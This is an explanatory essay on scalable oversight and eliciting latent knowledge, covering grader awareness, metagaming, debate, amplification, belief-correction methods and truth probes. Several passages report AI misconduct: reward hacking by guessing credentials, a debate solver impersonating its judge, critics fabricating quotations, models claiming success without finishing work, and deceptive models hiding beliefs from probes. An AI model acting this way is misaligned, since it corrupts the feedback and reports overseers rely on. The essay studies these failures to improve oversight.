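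The tool's output can include made-up details, so the researchers checked it against a simpler measure of the model's internal activity, and the results broadly agreed. They also studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released, and the differences may be important.

Anthropic researchers then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity associated with being graded and giving the model coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls and to advertise its own good conduct. Graders had rewarded these habits of presentation, though it isn't obvious that anybody wants them. The researchers saw no dramatic rise in bad behavior, which suggests that the model's good behavior didn't depend heavily on the awareness. They did not test whether strengthening the awareness would make the model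 cheat more.

Awareness of graders affects this model's behavior, but the effects found so far are mostly superficial. The same internal activity was also weaker in real use than in the training tasks concerned, which is a reason to doubt that the habit carries over in full. Some behavior may therefore look well established in training and then fade in use.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model explicitly mentioned grading more often in coding tasks than in alignment training. On matched coding tasks, it did so about as often as an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. These results can't show whether unstated thoughts about grading have become more or less common since Mythos 5. The model is also unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes explicit mentions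 a less reliable guide to how often it considers grading.

The same assessment includes a clearer case of a habit carrying over. Some computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and the model then did similar things in tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic checked all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training. A model can learn that guessing credentials works without thinking about a grader, so this is stronger evidence that bad habits spread than that the habit of modeling graders does.

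### Gaming, or reading an unclear question?

In August 2026 a critic of the metagaming study argued that much of what the study counted as metagaming was ordinary reading, because anyone who gets an unclear request wonders who wrote it and why. Suppose two people write the same prompt. One wants the model to think only about the task, while the other expects it to consider how somebody will judge the result, since that is part of knowing what a good job would be. Reasoning about how the result will be judged would count as metagaming for the first author but not for the second, yet the model sees the same words and can't consider which author wrote them without thinking about more than the task.

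The critic's favorite example is a transcript in which o3 is given a multiple-choice question inside a question about whether the text is part of a process by which developers oversee the model's behavior. o3 reasons at length about where the question came from and what answer its author would consider right. The critic had to look up the original research paper to answer the question, and asked whether that was metagaming too.

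Schoen replied that this transcript was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can get, and conceded that the study should have explained this. In clearer examples, the model is given an ordinary task and reasons about monitors and hidden scoring that the task never mentions. The study also says that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose and that a better one would be welcome.

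As the critic says, a count of metagaming includes both sensible interpretation and attempts to please a grader, so the percentages are a poor measure of gaming. But the prompts stayed the same throughout training, so their lack of clarity can't by itself explain why metagaming rose. A more capable model might interpret prompts more thoroughly, but then it should have done so in both versions of the deployment questions. The toy environment's instructions were also clear once they explicitly ruled out following the hint.

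### Do current models play the training game?

The critic accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, but doubts that they do so everywhere. A model that treated every conversation as an exam would waste effort looking for grading criteria that didn't exist. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, couldn't give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its main benchmark because the model cheated so often. But the critic used the same model almost every day to discuss software design and write code, and never noticed it cheating.

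On this view, training mostly leaves a model with reflexes in everyday use. A model that has learned to describe itself as honest because graders like it will keep doing so even after a user says it's irritating, whereas a model that was tracking its judge would stop. Anthropic's finding about habits of presentation fits this view well.

The critic also describes an informal experiment. When a model had to raise a score that an AI judge gave its work, it focused on the number and produced solutions that met the letter of the criteria but not their purpose. When it got the same criteria as a description of what was wanted, with no score, its work was much closer to what the critic had in mind. The model knew the standards in both cases but used them differently. This is one person's experience, not a controlled study, but a controlled version would be easy to run.

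Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports worse experiences in everyday use. It describes models that aim to appear successful, and suggests that training tasks that reward appearances may be one cause. It also says that models often seem to barely try on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. Its author often leaves models to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, and thinks that people who work closely with a model see fewer of these problems. A reader of the critic's essay had noticed the same pattern. The model did well under supervision, but after hours alone with instructions to make every test pass, it reported success without finishing the work.

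So the two sides may be describing different uses of the same models. Long unsupervised tasks with a clear endpoint resemble training tasks, while a conversation about design does not.

Even people who are worried about current models disagree on whether this amounts to playing the training game. One skeptic said it doesn't, because models don't actively work out how training scores them and act on that in unfamiliar settings. The Redwood post's author was less sure, and thought that Anthropic's models probably didn't do this with even moderate competence but that some of OpenAI's, perhaps older ones, probably did. The best-documented candidate is the late version of o3, though that version was never released to the public.

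### When the grader is a person

Cotra's Alex learned from human judges, but most of the graders in these training runs are programs or other AI models. A program that runs hidden tests on code has no beliefs to simulate. To predict its verdict, a model has to guess what the tests check, which doesn't require any idea of what a person would think.

AI graders are closer to human judges, since they apply standards that people wrote and learned much of their judgment from human text. Exploitative awareness in Mythos 5 turned up almost entirely in tasks where the model had a good chance of exploiting an AI grader, but the model learned how to present its work in those tasks. The evidence on grader awareness doesn't show models replacing a true answer with a false one that their grader would believe, as a human simulator would.

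A simulator also needs a fairly exact idea of its judge, including what the judge has seen. In its written reasoning, o3 was often vague about this. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, sometimes confused training with testing, and used the name "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety. Such a vague idea may make a model cautious or eager to pass, but it isn't enough to predict which deception would fool a particular judge.

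Human simulation doesn't require situational awareness in any case, since a model can learn how people draw conclusions from ordinary text.

Awareness could still make the simulation more accurate. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong because a fake fooled the labelers. A model that predicts what people in general would believe might foresee 20 of those mistakes and match 990 labels. A model that also knows these labelers had only a few seconds with a blurred picture might foresee all 30 and match 1,000. Training would then favor the better-informed simulator over the cruder one, but only by ten labels, while the cruder one already beats an honest reporter by 20.

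Situational awareness could also turn a human simulator into a reward-seeker, because predicting the score gets a model more reward than predicting what a person would believe wherever the two differ. Cotra's argument therefore gives more reason to expect gaming than human simulation.

Researchers could look for human simulation more directly by testing versions of a model saved at different points in training. They could choose medical questions that the model reliably answers correctly but most people get wrong, and tell each version that either doctors or the public will rate its answers. A model might reasonably explain things differently to the two groups, but the facts should stay the same. If later versions gave doctors the right answers but increasingly repeated common mistakes to the public, the model would be using its knowledge of its graders to decide what to report as true.

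## Can the overseer be improved until simulating it is acceptable?

If a model is going to simulate its judge, developers could try to make the judge more accurate. In the earlier example, people got 60 of 100 hard questions right, so the human simulator did too. Suppose extra time, tools and AI help raised the judge's score to 95. A model that simulated this amplified overseer would also get 95 right. It still wouldn't report what it knew, but that would affect only five answers.

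### Which judge would the model simulate?

Iterated amplification builds a better judge out of many ordinary ones. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands them to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers train a model to imitate the person and the assistants together, use copies of that model as the next assistants, and repeat. Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions, and the first assistants each imitate one person working alone. The first model then imitates 11 people, the second 111 and the third 1,111. A simulator trained this way would give the answer that the whole group would reach together.

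In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, this should let the judge settle questions that would be too hard to settle alone. The model would then simulate what the judge believes after hearing both sides.

Christiano described a more abstract judge in 2021, an idealized human answerer. He supposed that a person has a picture of which events can happen, how likely they are, and what each would look like on camera. The idealized answerer keeps the person's concepts but reasons with them perfectly. If *q* is the question, *ω* the footage, *s* a possible course of events, *P* the person's probabilities and *O*(*s*) what the camera would show, it gives

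Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))

Suppose a guard thinks there is a 1% chance that a thief has looped the camera's footage. A loop would make the picture flicker half the time, while an honest camera flickers like that once in 10,000 recordings. A busy guard sees the flicker and thinks nothing of it. The idealized answerer calculates

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 98%

and reports a loop. But no amount of inference helps with a trick that isn't in the guard's picture of the world at all, because a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. The guard could allow for "some trick I can't imagine", but if the faked footage looks exactly like honest footage, this makes the guard equally suspicious of both.

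These judges are hypothetical, which makes them hard to simulate. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask in *Conditioning Predictive Models* what people could safely do with a purely predictive model if nobody solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. One idea is to show the model a researcher starting a project and have it predict what the researcher will have written a year later. The model could even predict the work of people more capable than any it has seen, but only work that a human could conceivably do.

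The problem is that such a model infers what most likely produced a description instead of taking it at face value. Given a description saying that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, and background information that he grew up there, it may infer that there has been an earthquake.

This matters most when the text describes a situation that could not occur, such as a person giving a verdict after consulting a thousand perfect copies of themselves. Since no such person exists, a good predictor may treat the text as probably written by an AI and predict what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues have a similar worry about amplification, because it trains a model on its own outputs. If the model ever began predicting a malicious AI that was only pretending to take part, later models predicting the result of the procedure would predict that AI too. Hubinger and colleagues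 think amplification might still overcome this, since a model that correctly predicts where the procedure will end up should ideally get there sooner.

### Three attempts to find better labels

Christiano and colleagues set most of these worries aside by assuming that methods like debate and amplification worked as well as anyone could hope. They then asked whether better labels would be enough to rule out a human simulator.

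Suppose the trusted operator from the builder and breaker's game stages and labels 1,000 scenes. A watcher would misjudge 200 of them, including 10 that fool even the predictor. A reporter that simulates the watcher would match 800 of the operator's labels and the direct translator would match 990, so training should favor honesty.

In the counterexample, *better inference within human concepts*, the breaker proposes a reporter that simulates a more patient watcher. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to infer about as well as the predictor predicts. It then misses the 10 scenes that the predictor got wrong, matches the other 990 labels, and ties with the direct translator. This reporter is close to Christiano's idealized answerer and fails in the same case, when the vault's AI uses physics that no human knows.

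The next attempt was to teach people the physics. In what the report calls "doing science", AI assistants would help them run experiments, consider new hypotheses and learn whatever they could. The operator could then stage thefts that depend on the new knowledge, and a reporter that simulated an uneducated watcher, however patient, would give wrong answers about them.

This fails if gradient descent can reach some knowledge with less effort than science can. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor's settings until its forecasts are right, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. People change their minds through arguments and experiments they can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain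 why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more compute to train.

The amount of computation matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that needs only slightly more of it than building the vault's AI without any safeguard. Suppose the unsafe system takes 100 units of computation and a safe one may take at most 110. If teaching people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000 units, they will reach the limit with much of it untaught. A reporter can then simulate the best-educated overseer possible within that limit. It matches every label anyone can produce, but it fails to report a theft that relies on something the overseer wasn't taught.

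If gradient descent is so good at finding knowledge, people might use it on themselves. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which has three steps:

1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people would make, with AI help, if they adopted a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the most accurate forecasts.

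In symbols, the search looks for the change *c* that maximizes the probability people would give to the footage that the camera actually recorded:

*c\** = argmax<sub>*c*</sub> Σ log *P*<sub>human</sub>(*v₂* | *v₁*, *a*, *c*)

The search finds *c\** much as ordinary training found the predictor, so nobody has to discover it by experiment, and the gap between science and gradient descent should close. People adopt *c\**, operate the vault with it, and label the results.

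The counterexample here is *ontology mismatch*. The designers hope that *c\** will add facts about transistors without changing ideas like "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the best picture of the world doesn't contain those ideas. People who adopted it could forecast every frame of the footage but couldn't say whether the diamond was in the room, so they couldn't write the labels.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the simulation's code, along with a program that renders the simulation as video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code from scratch. But by studying the code and watching it run, people might find the part that corresponds to a diamond in a few years, and it might be obvious that they had it right.

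"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence between any model's concepts and their own, rather than relying on the chance that it might be obvious. It calls this problem ontology identification. Designers who simply search for a correspondence that fits some labelled examples may get a human simulator again. The report therefore looks for ways to make training favor honesty when the labels can't.

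Giving the overseer more evidence, rather than more reasoning ability, has similar problems. AI helpers could add sensors until simulating a person's view of them all was more complicated than telling the truth. Christiano considered this in 2021 and had several doubts. People would have to trust sensors they didn't understand. Even a very clever helper might only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras. A simulator might also skip the details and work out roughly what the helpers would find. He suspected that the approach would either work completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give honesty only a modest advantage. He also found it odd to build physical instruments to find out something the model already knows.

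### Does the overseer have to be perfect?

A critic could reply that each of these failures requires bad luck. Either gradient descent has to find important knowledge that science can't practically reach, or the best description of the world has to leave out diamonds. Christiano and colleagues don't say that either is likely. Ontology mismatch seems less of a danger for a model trained on human writing, which is full of human concepts, than for one trained only on sensor data.

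The sequence can also be read as a record of progress. At the start, the simulator missed anything a casual viewer would miss. Most users would be delighted with the final version, which missed only what the best-informed people in the world would miss even with all the AI help they could get.

The more options a system searches, the more the overseer's remaining mistakes matter. In the earlier vault example, 10 plans out of 10,000 tampered with the camera. Suppose a better overseer recognizes the tampering in nine of them. If the vault draws 1,000 plans and picks the best-looking one, the chance that it picks a tampering plan falls from 63% to about 10%. This is a large improvement, but drawing 10,000 plans brings the chance back to 63%. Making the overseer ten times harder to fool allows about ten times as much search at the same risk.

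So an imperfect overseer may be good enough for a system that searches moderately, provided the overseer improves as the system does. The evidence on whether oversight can keep up is not encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes work by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games. Debate did best when the gap in ability was held fixed, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

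### Does debate make a better supervisor?

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) combined debate with weak-to-strong training. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. Four 7-billion-parameter models, each reading different debates, learned from true labels to judge the answers. The researchers averaged the four models' judgments on new questions and trained the larger model on those averages.

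| Task | Accuracy, ordinary weak labels | Accuracy, debate-aided labels | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate-aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 91.5% | 92.6% | 44% | 77% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 88.0% | 88.7% | 51% | 69% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 88.2% | 88.8% | 30% | 57% |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | 49.5% | 50.2% | 35% | 70% |

The PGR figures make the result look better than it is. The gap between supervisor and ceiling was only two to four points, so a gain of one point or less recovers a large share of it. On the chatbot task, even the model trained on true labels was right only 50.8% of the time, so recovering 70% of the gap there is not much of an achievement. Debate also seems to have needed the team of four supervisors to make much difference. With one debate-aided supervisor, accuracy on the science questions was 91.7%, barely above the 91.5%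 without debate.

The study measured PGR from the accuracy of the *unaided* small model, so better labels raise PGR even if the student copies its supervisor exactly as much as before. This measure is fine if the aim is a supervisor worth copying, but it doesn't show whether the student copied less.

Debate has not consistently helped the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found that when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, the judge did better with debate than when answering directly. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

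Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation, based on an experiment in which a stronger model solved programming and logic puzzles and a weaker one judged the solutions. In one condition the solver argued for its own answer, and in the other a critic also said whether it agreed. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved.

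In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. But it still matters whether the help makes the judge check more or just trust the critic, because a model that simulates an aided judge will also simulate the judge's credulity.

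In all of the work above, the debaters weren't trained to beat their judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on hard math problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers and never learned from its mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If the judge voted for the solution a fraction *r* of the time, the solver earned *r* and the critic earned 1 − *r*.

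Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. It wrote comments in the judge's voice, declared problems flawed and asserted things with great authority. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate. The solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

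With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the stability more important than the two-point improvement. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before the accuracy collapsed.

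However, the critic wasn't entirely honest. With no word limit, it won almost every time by being long-winded, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but cut off explanations that might have been useful. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations too.

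They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the *true* verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, even though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it didn't have to convince anyone. This is a problem for the plan to improve the overseer, because a model may know the answer and be rewarded only for getting it across, yet still fail to convince the judge.

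### Will people still have anything to add?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people helped by a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model did alone. For some of the questions, people had five minutes with a story of roughly 5,000 words, which would take 15 to 30 minutes to read properly.

One critic was not very impressed that people working with the model beat the model alone, since people were still better than the model at some parts of the task. Suppose a person and a model can each answer 60 of 100 questions, with 40 in common. Together they can answer 80. If a later model can answer 95, including all 60 that the person can, the person can't add any right answers and may only lead the team to reject some of the model's.

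A researcher who had done follow-up work agreed that complementary skills were probably the explanation. On exam-style questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some seemed to answer by themselves when they knew the answer and defer to the model when they didn't. In one transcript about a story, the model suggested an answer, the person asked for the passage that supported it, and the passage turned out to support a different answer. The model had read the whole story, but the person was the better reader. This is a good way to catch a 2022 model's mistakes, but it won't work on a model that reads better than its overseer.

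A defender replied that the boost is meant for the person, and that the test should be whether a weak person with a strong and mostly trustworthy AI can supervise a still stronger one. The critic agreed that beating unaided people was more interesting, since it meant the assisted people had got knowledge from the model that they lacked themselves. But the critic asked whether experts had labelled the assistant's training data. Even if they hadn't, the assistant might still have been imitating experts in its pretraining text, which is the limit Demski saw in weak-to-strong training. In the critic's view, amplification would eventually have to work by giving overseers more computing power than the model they oversee.

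This objection applies only partly to the newer debate results. Kenton and colleagues' judge was smaller than the model it judged but had a similar design and training, so it probably had few abilities that the stronger model lacked. Most of the help came from the stronger model's criticism. The similarity also makes the result harder to apply to people, whose failures may be quite different. The result applies more directly if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as the researchers suggest they might.

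### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Another approach changes how developers interpret the evaluator's verdict, without making the evaluator any less fallible. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) return to the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The person approved because they believed the robot had grasped it. If developers know this, they can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to what the robot actually did, which was hover in front of the camera.

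Like the AI agents' label-correcting method, this predicts the evaluator's mistakes in order to remove them.

Lang and Forré describe behavior by a list of features that the evaluator cares about. Let *λ*(*ξ*) be how strongly each feature is really present in behavior *ξ*, let *ε*(*o*) be how strongly the evaluator believes each is present after seeing *o*, and let *R* be how much the evaluator likes each one. Then

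- the evaluator's feedback is *ε*(*o*) · *R*
- the true value is *λ*(*ξ*) · *R*

Developers see the feedback, and the method assumes they know *ε* and *λ*. They solve for *R*, then use it to score what really happened.

Suppose an evaluator misses a security hole in a program and gives it 1 point for working. The evaluator then notices a hole in another working program and gives that one −3. A working program is therefore worth 1 point and a hole is worth −4, so the developers can rescore the first program as 1 − 4 = −3.

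This works only because the evaluator noticed a hole once. If they had never noticed one, their feedback would be equally consistent with hating security holes and with loving them, and a model trained on it might learn to add more. The central condition, which Lang and Forré call completeness, rules this out. It holds if everything that can really happen is a weighted mixture of things the evaluator has at some point believed they were seeing:

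*λ*(*ξ*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *Z<sub>ξo</sub>* *ε*(*o*)

The evaluator can be wrong about any particular case, as long as their beliefs vary enough across cases to reveal how much they value everything that matters. Background knowledge can fill some of the gaps. For example, if developers know that two features always have opposite values to the evaluator, they need to learn only one of those values.

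Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. Developers can use a different belief model if it is rich enough to reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one could. Such a model "covers" the true one, and if it is also complete, it gives the right answer. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so developers may need more varied feedback to resolve it.

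They suggest building the covering model from a large AI model's internal features. Some researchers already use tools called sparse autoencoders to translate a model's internal activity into concepts people recognize, which is roughly what the theory requires. So far the proposal includes proofs and toy examples, but no test on a real system.

It also doesn't fully avoid the original problem. If developers know that the guard believes the diamond is safe, they can infer how much the guard values a safe diamond. But to correct the guard's approval of an empty pedestal, they still need *λ*, which requires some way to learn that the pedestal is empty.

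## Can a model's own beliefs be told apart from its model of human beliefs?

If the vault's predictor has inferred that the pedestal is empty, researchers might be able to read this from its internal activity without asking a person to judge the scene. But a model that predicts people well may also represent what the guard believes. Both representations would be truth-like features, meaning that they behave like a truth value. One tracks whether a statement is true and the other tracks whether a human would say it is true, and they agree on most questions.

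In 2022 Collin Burns, who wanted a method that works on real networks rather than in every imaginable case, suggested how to tell the two apart in a superhuman language model. His plan depends on three hypotheses:

1. The model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them and list them.
3. One of them is whether a statement is actually true, as far as the model knows.

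Burns expected a short list of candidates because few points of view are useful on most questions. It may help a model to consider whether a claim is true and whether a person would believe it, but it rarely helps to consider whether Bill Gates in particular would. Burns guessed that two to eight candidates would remain, and thought that even 1,024 probably wouldn't make much difference.

Burns's argument for the third hypothesis starts with a list of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough text predictor that knows the answer to the next question should give it correctly, because the earlier answers were correct. To do this, it has to detect that they were true. Burns put the chance that a superhuman model would represent truth in this way, or would be easy to modify so that it did, at about 75–80%. One reader also thought the odds were better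 than even, but saw less reason to expect a simple representation for things that humans don't understand.

The remaining task is to pick the model's own belief from the list. Burns proposed using questions on which people have no opinion. Suppose researchers find two truth-like features in the vault's predictor and don't know which is which:

| Probability of "yes" | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
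| Did wire 4,071 carry a current at noon? | 50% | 98% |
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | 97% | 3% |

Nobody has any idea about the wire, so a feature that tracks human belief should be near 50%. Feature B is confident, so it must be the model's own belief, and the researchers should trust it about the diamond.

### People who are confident and wrong

A reader objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be. The guard has watched the footage, believes it shows everything relevant, and is sure the diamond is safe. The feature for human beliefs would then indicate as much confidence as the feature for the model's own beliefs. Burns replied that the researchers choose the questions for this step, so they can choose ones they know people have no real opinion on. The reader agreed that this might work.

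I think Burns is right about the guard, since the wire question identifies feature B before anyone asks about the diamond. But the test only rules out features that register uncertainty about the wire. The model might also have a feature for what an electrician with a voltmeter would believe, and that feature would pass.

Burns considered a harder case, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say. That feature could be confident about everything. As a rough sketch of an answer, he suggested that an AI has to keep track of its lies to tell them deliberately. If so, the points on which the misaligned and honest features disagree should be easier to predict from the misaligned AI's representations than from the honest ones.

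The same reader worried about a deceptive model that hides its beliefs. If it understood its situation, it might perform well in training but, when people used it, produce only internal activity that fits a human simulator's beliefs. The researchers would then find no feature B. Burns's plan doesn't cover this case because he assumed that the model wouldn't actively hide its representations. The reader thought that covering it would require some check during training that the process was selecting against the human simulator.

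### Searching for consistency

Burns had a method for finding candidates. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like feature without using any labels. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
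2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activity, to give each version a probability of being true.

The probe has no answers to learn from, so its loss rewards two properties that truth should have. If *p*(*x*⁺) is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*(*x*⁻) for the "No" version, the loss for each question is

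[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes the smaller of the two probabilities. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero only when the probe assigns a probability of 1 to one answer and 0 to the other.

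The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and balancing their answers between the two options. A probe trained on true labels averaged 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly. The probe on that model's internal activity stayed accurate, at 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

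In 2022 it was surprising that a method that used no labels could do this at all, but the comparison slightly favored the probe. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which meant the probe could never score below 50%.

Burns pointed out that the experiment also didn't test whether the method can separate a model's belief from a human's. He guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say is true.

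### Finding whatever stands out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe give *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The loss is

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

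A probe that answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to all others gets a perfect score. The theorems also show that, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way with the same loss. They don't show that a linear probe can express these alternatives or that training will find them.

Their experiments show that training does find some of them. In one, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes should have learned whether the review was positive. Instead, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes predicted the random word perfectly.

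In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice and described her as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. It never gave her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

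This is close to the failure that matters for human simulation, since the probe's output matches what a mistaken person would say. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track anyone's beliefs. In the film reviews, a probe could do equally well by checking whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. Probes trained on true labels worked well in every experiment, so the right answers were still present in the models' internal activity, but the unsupervised methods failed to pick them out.

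Adding more consistency rules could remove features like "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would remove simulated beliefs, because a sensible person's beliefs are consistent too. They also reject Burns's first hypothesis. A model would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people when predicting text from the internet, so it might represent many sets of beliefs.

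A reader of Burns's proposal argued that the list of candidates could be astronomically long. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts on separate axes, with +1 for each statement and −1 for its negation. Any pattern of +1 and −1 weights on those axes gives each statement and its negation opposite, confident scores. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such patterns, and identifying the right one takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, as much work as labeling every fact. The reader considered this storage scheme unlikely but thought real networks might store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans don't. Ten groups would give 1,024 patterns.

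Another reader replied that a network's parameters limit how many features it can contain. This limit applies to features the model computes, but the first reader meant any direction that passes the consistency test, whether or not the model uses it.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods. It added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to each math problem. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, even though some of them had trained on true labels for easier questions. Stylistic changes had a smaller effect, with extra punctuation usually lowering accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2.

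They also found a problem for Burns's way of choosing between features, which requires a feature's confidence to be meaningful. The methods gave nearly as much confidence to political value judgments as to math. On a measure where 50% means equal confidence in both, no method reached 60%.

One result is more encouraging for Burns's idea that truth may be on the list even if it isn't the first thing a search finds. When the task was to judge whether political claims were true, only combinations of many probes followed the truth more closely than they followed political leaning. But these combinations didn't work reliably on the other tests.

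### Probes for two points of view

Other researchers have looked directly for separate representations of the facts and of somebody's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories like this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, so her belief matches the facts, while in the other she doesn't see it and her belief is false.

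The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained linear probes on the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a small language model. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many parts of the network could predict the truth. Probes on most parts could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy. A single probe could also distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief, including the two in which Noor is wrong.

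So the two representations can be separated in cases where they conflict. To find out whether the model uses them, Zhu and colleagues changed its internal activity as it answered questions about what the characters believed:

| Correct answers | Character is right | Character is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 95% | 33% |
| Activity pushed in a random direction | 97% | 33% |
| Pushed toward "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

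The push doubled accuracy on stories with a mistaken character, so the direction does affect the answers. Part of the gain may come from a general tendency to assume that characters are mistaken. On a harder task, working out a belief from someone's actions, the same kind of push raised accuracy from 22% to 44% for mistaken characters but lowered it from 91% to 61% for characters who weren't mistaken.

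Bortoletto and colleagues later found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more accurately, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also found representations of belief in a model that processes video. Probes on one part of its network could read both what had happened and what a character thought had happened, and could distinguish different combinations of the two.

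In all these experiments, the facts are in the story or the video. The model's "own" belief is what any attentive reader or viewer would conclude, and the researchers used correct labels to find it. In the vault, they would have to train the probe on scenes they understand and hope it is still accurate on scenes they don't.

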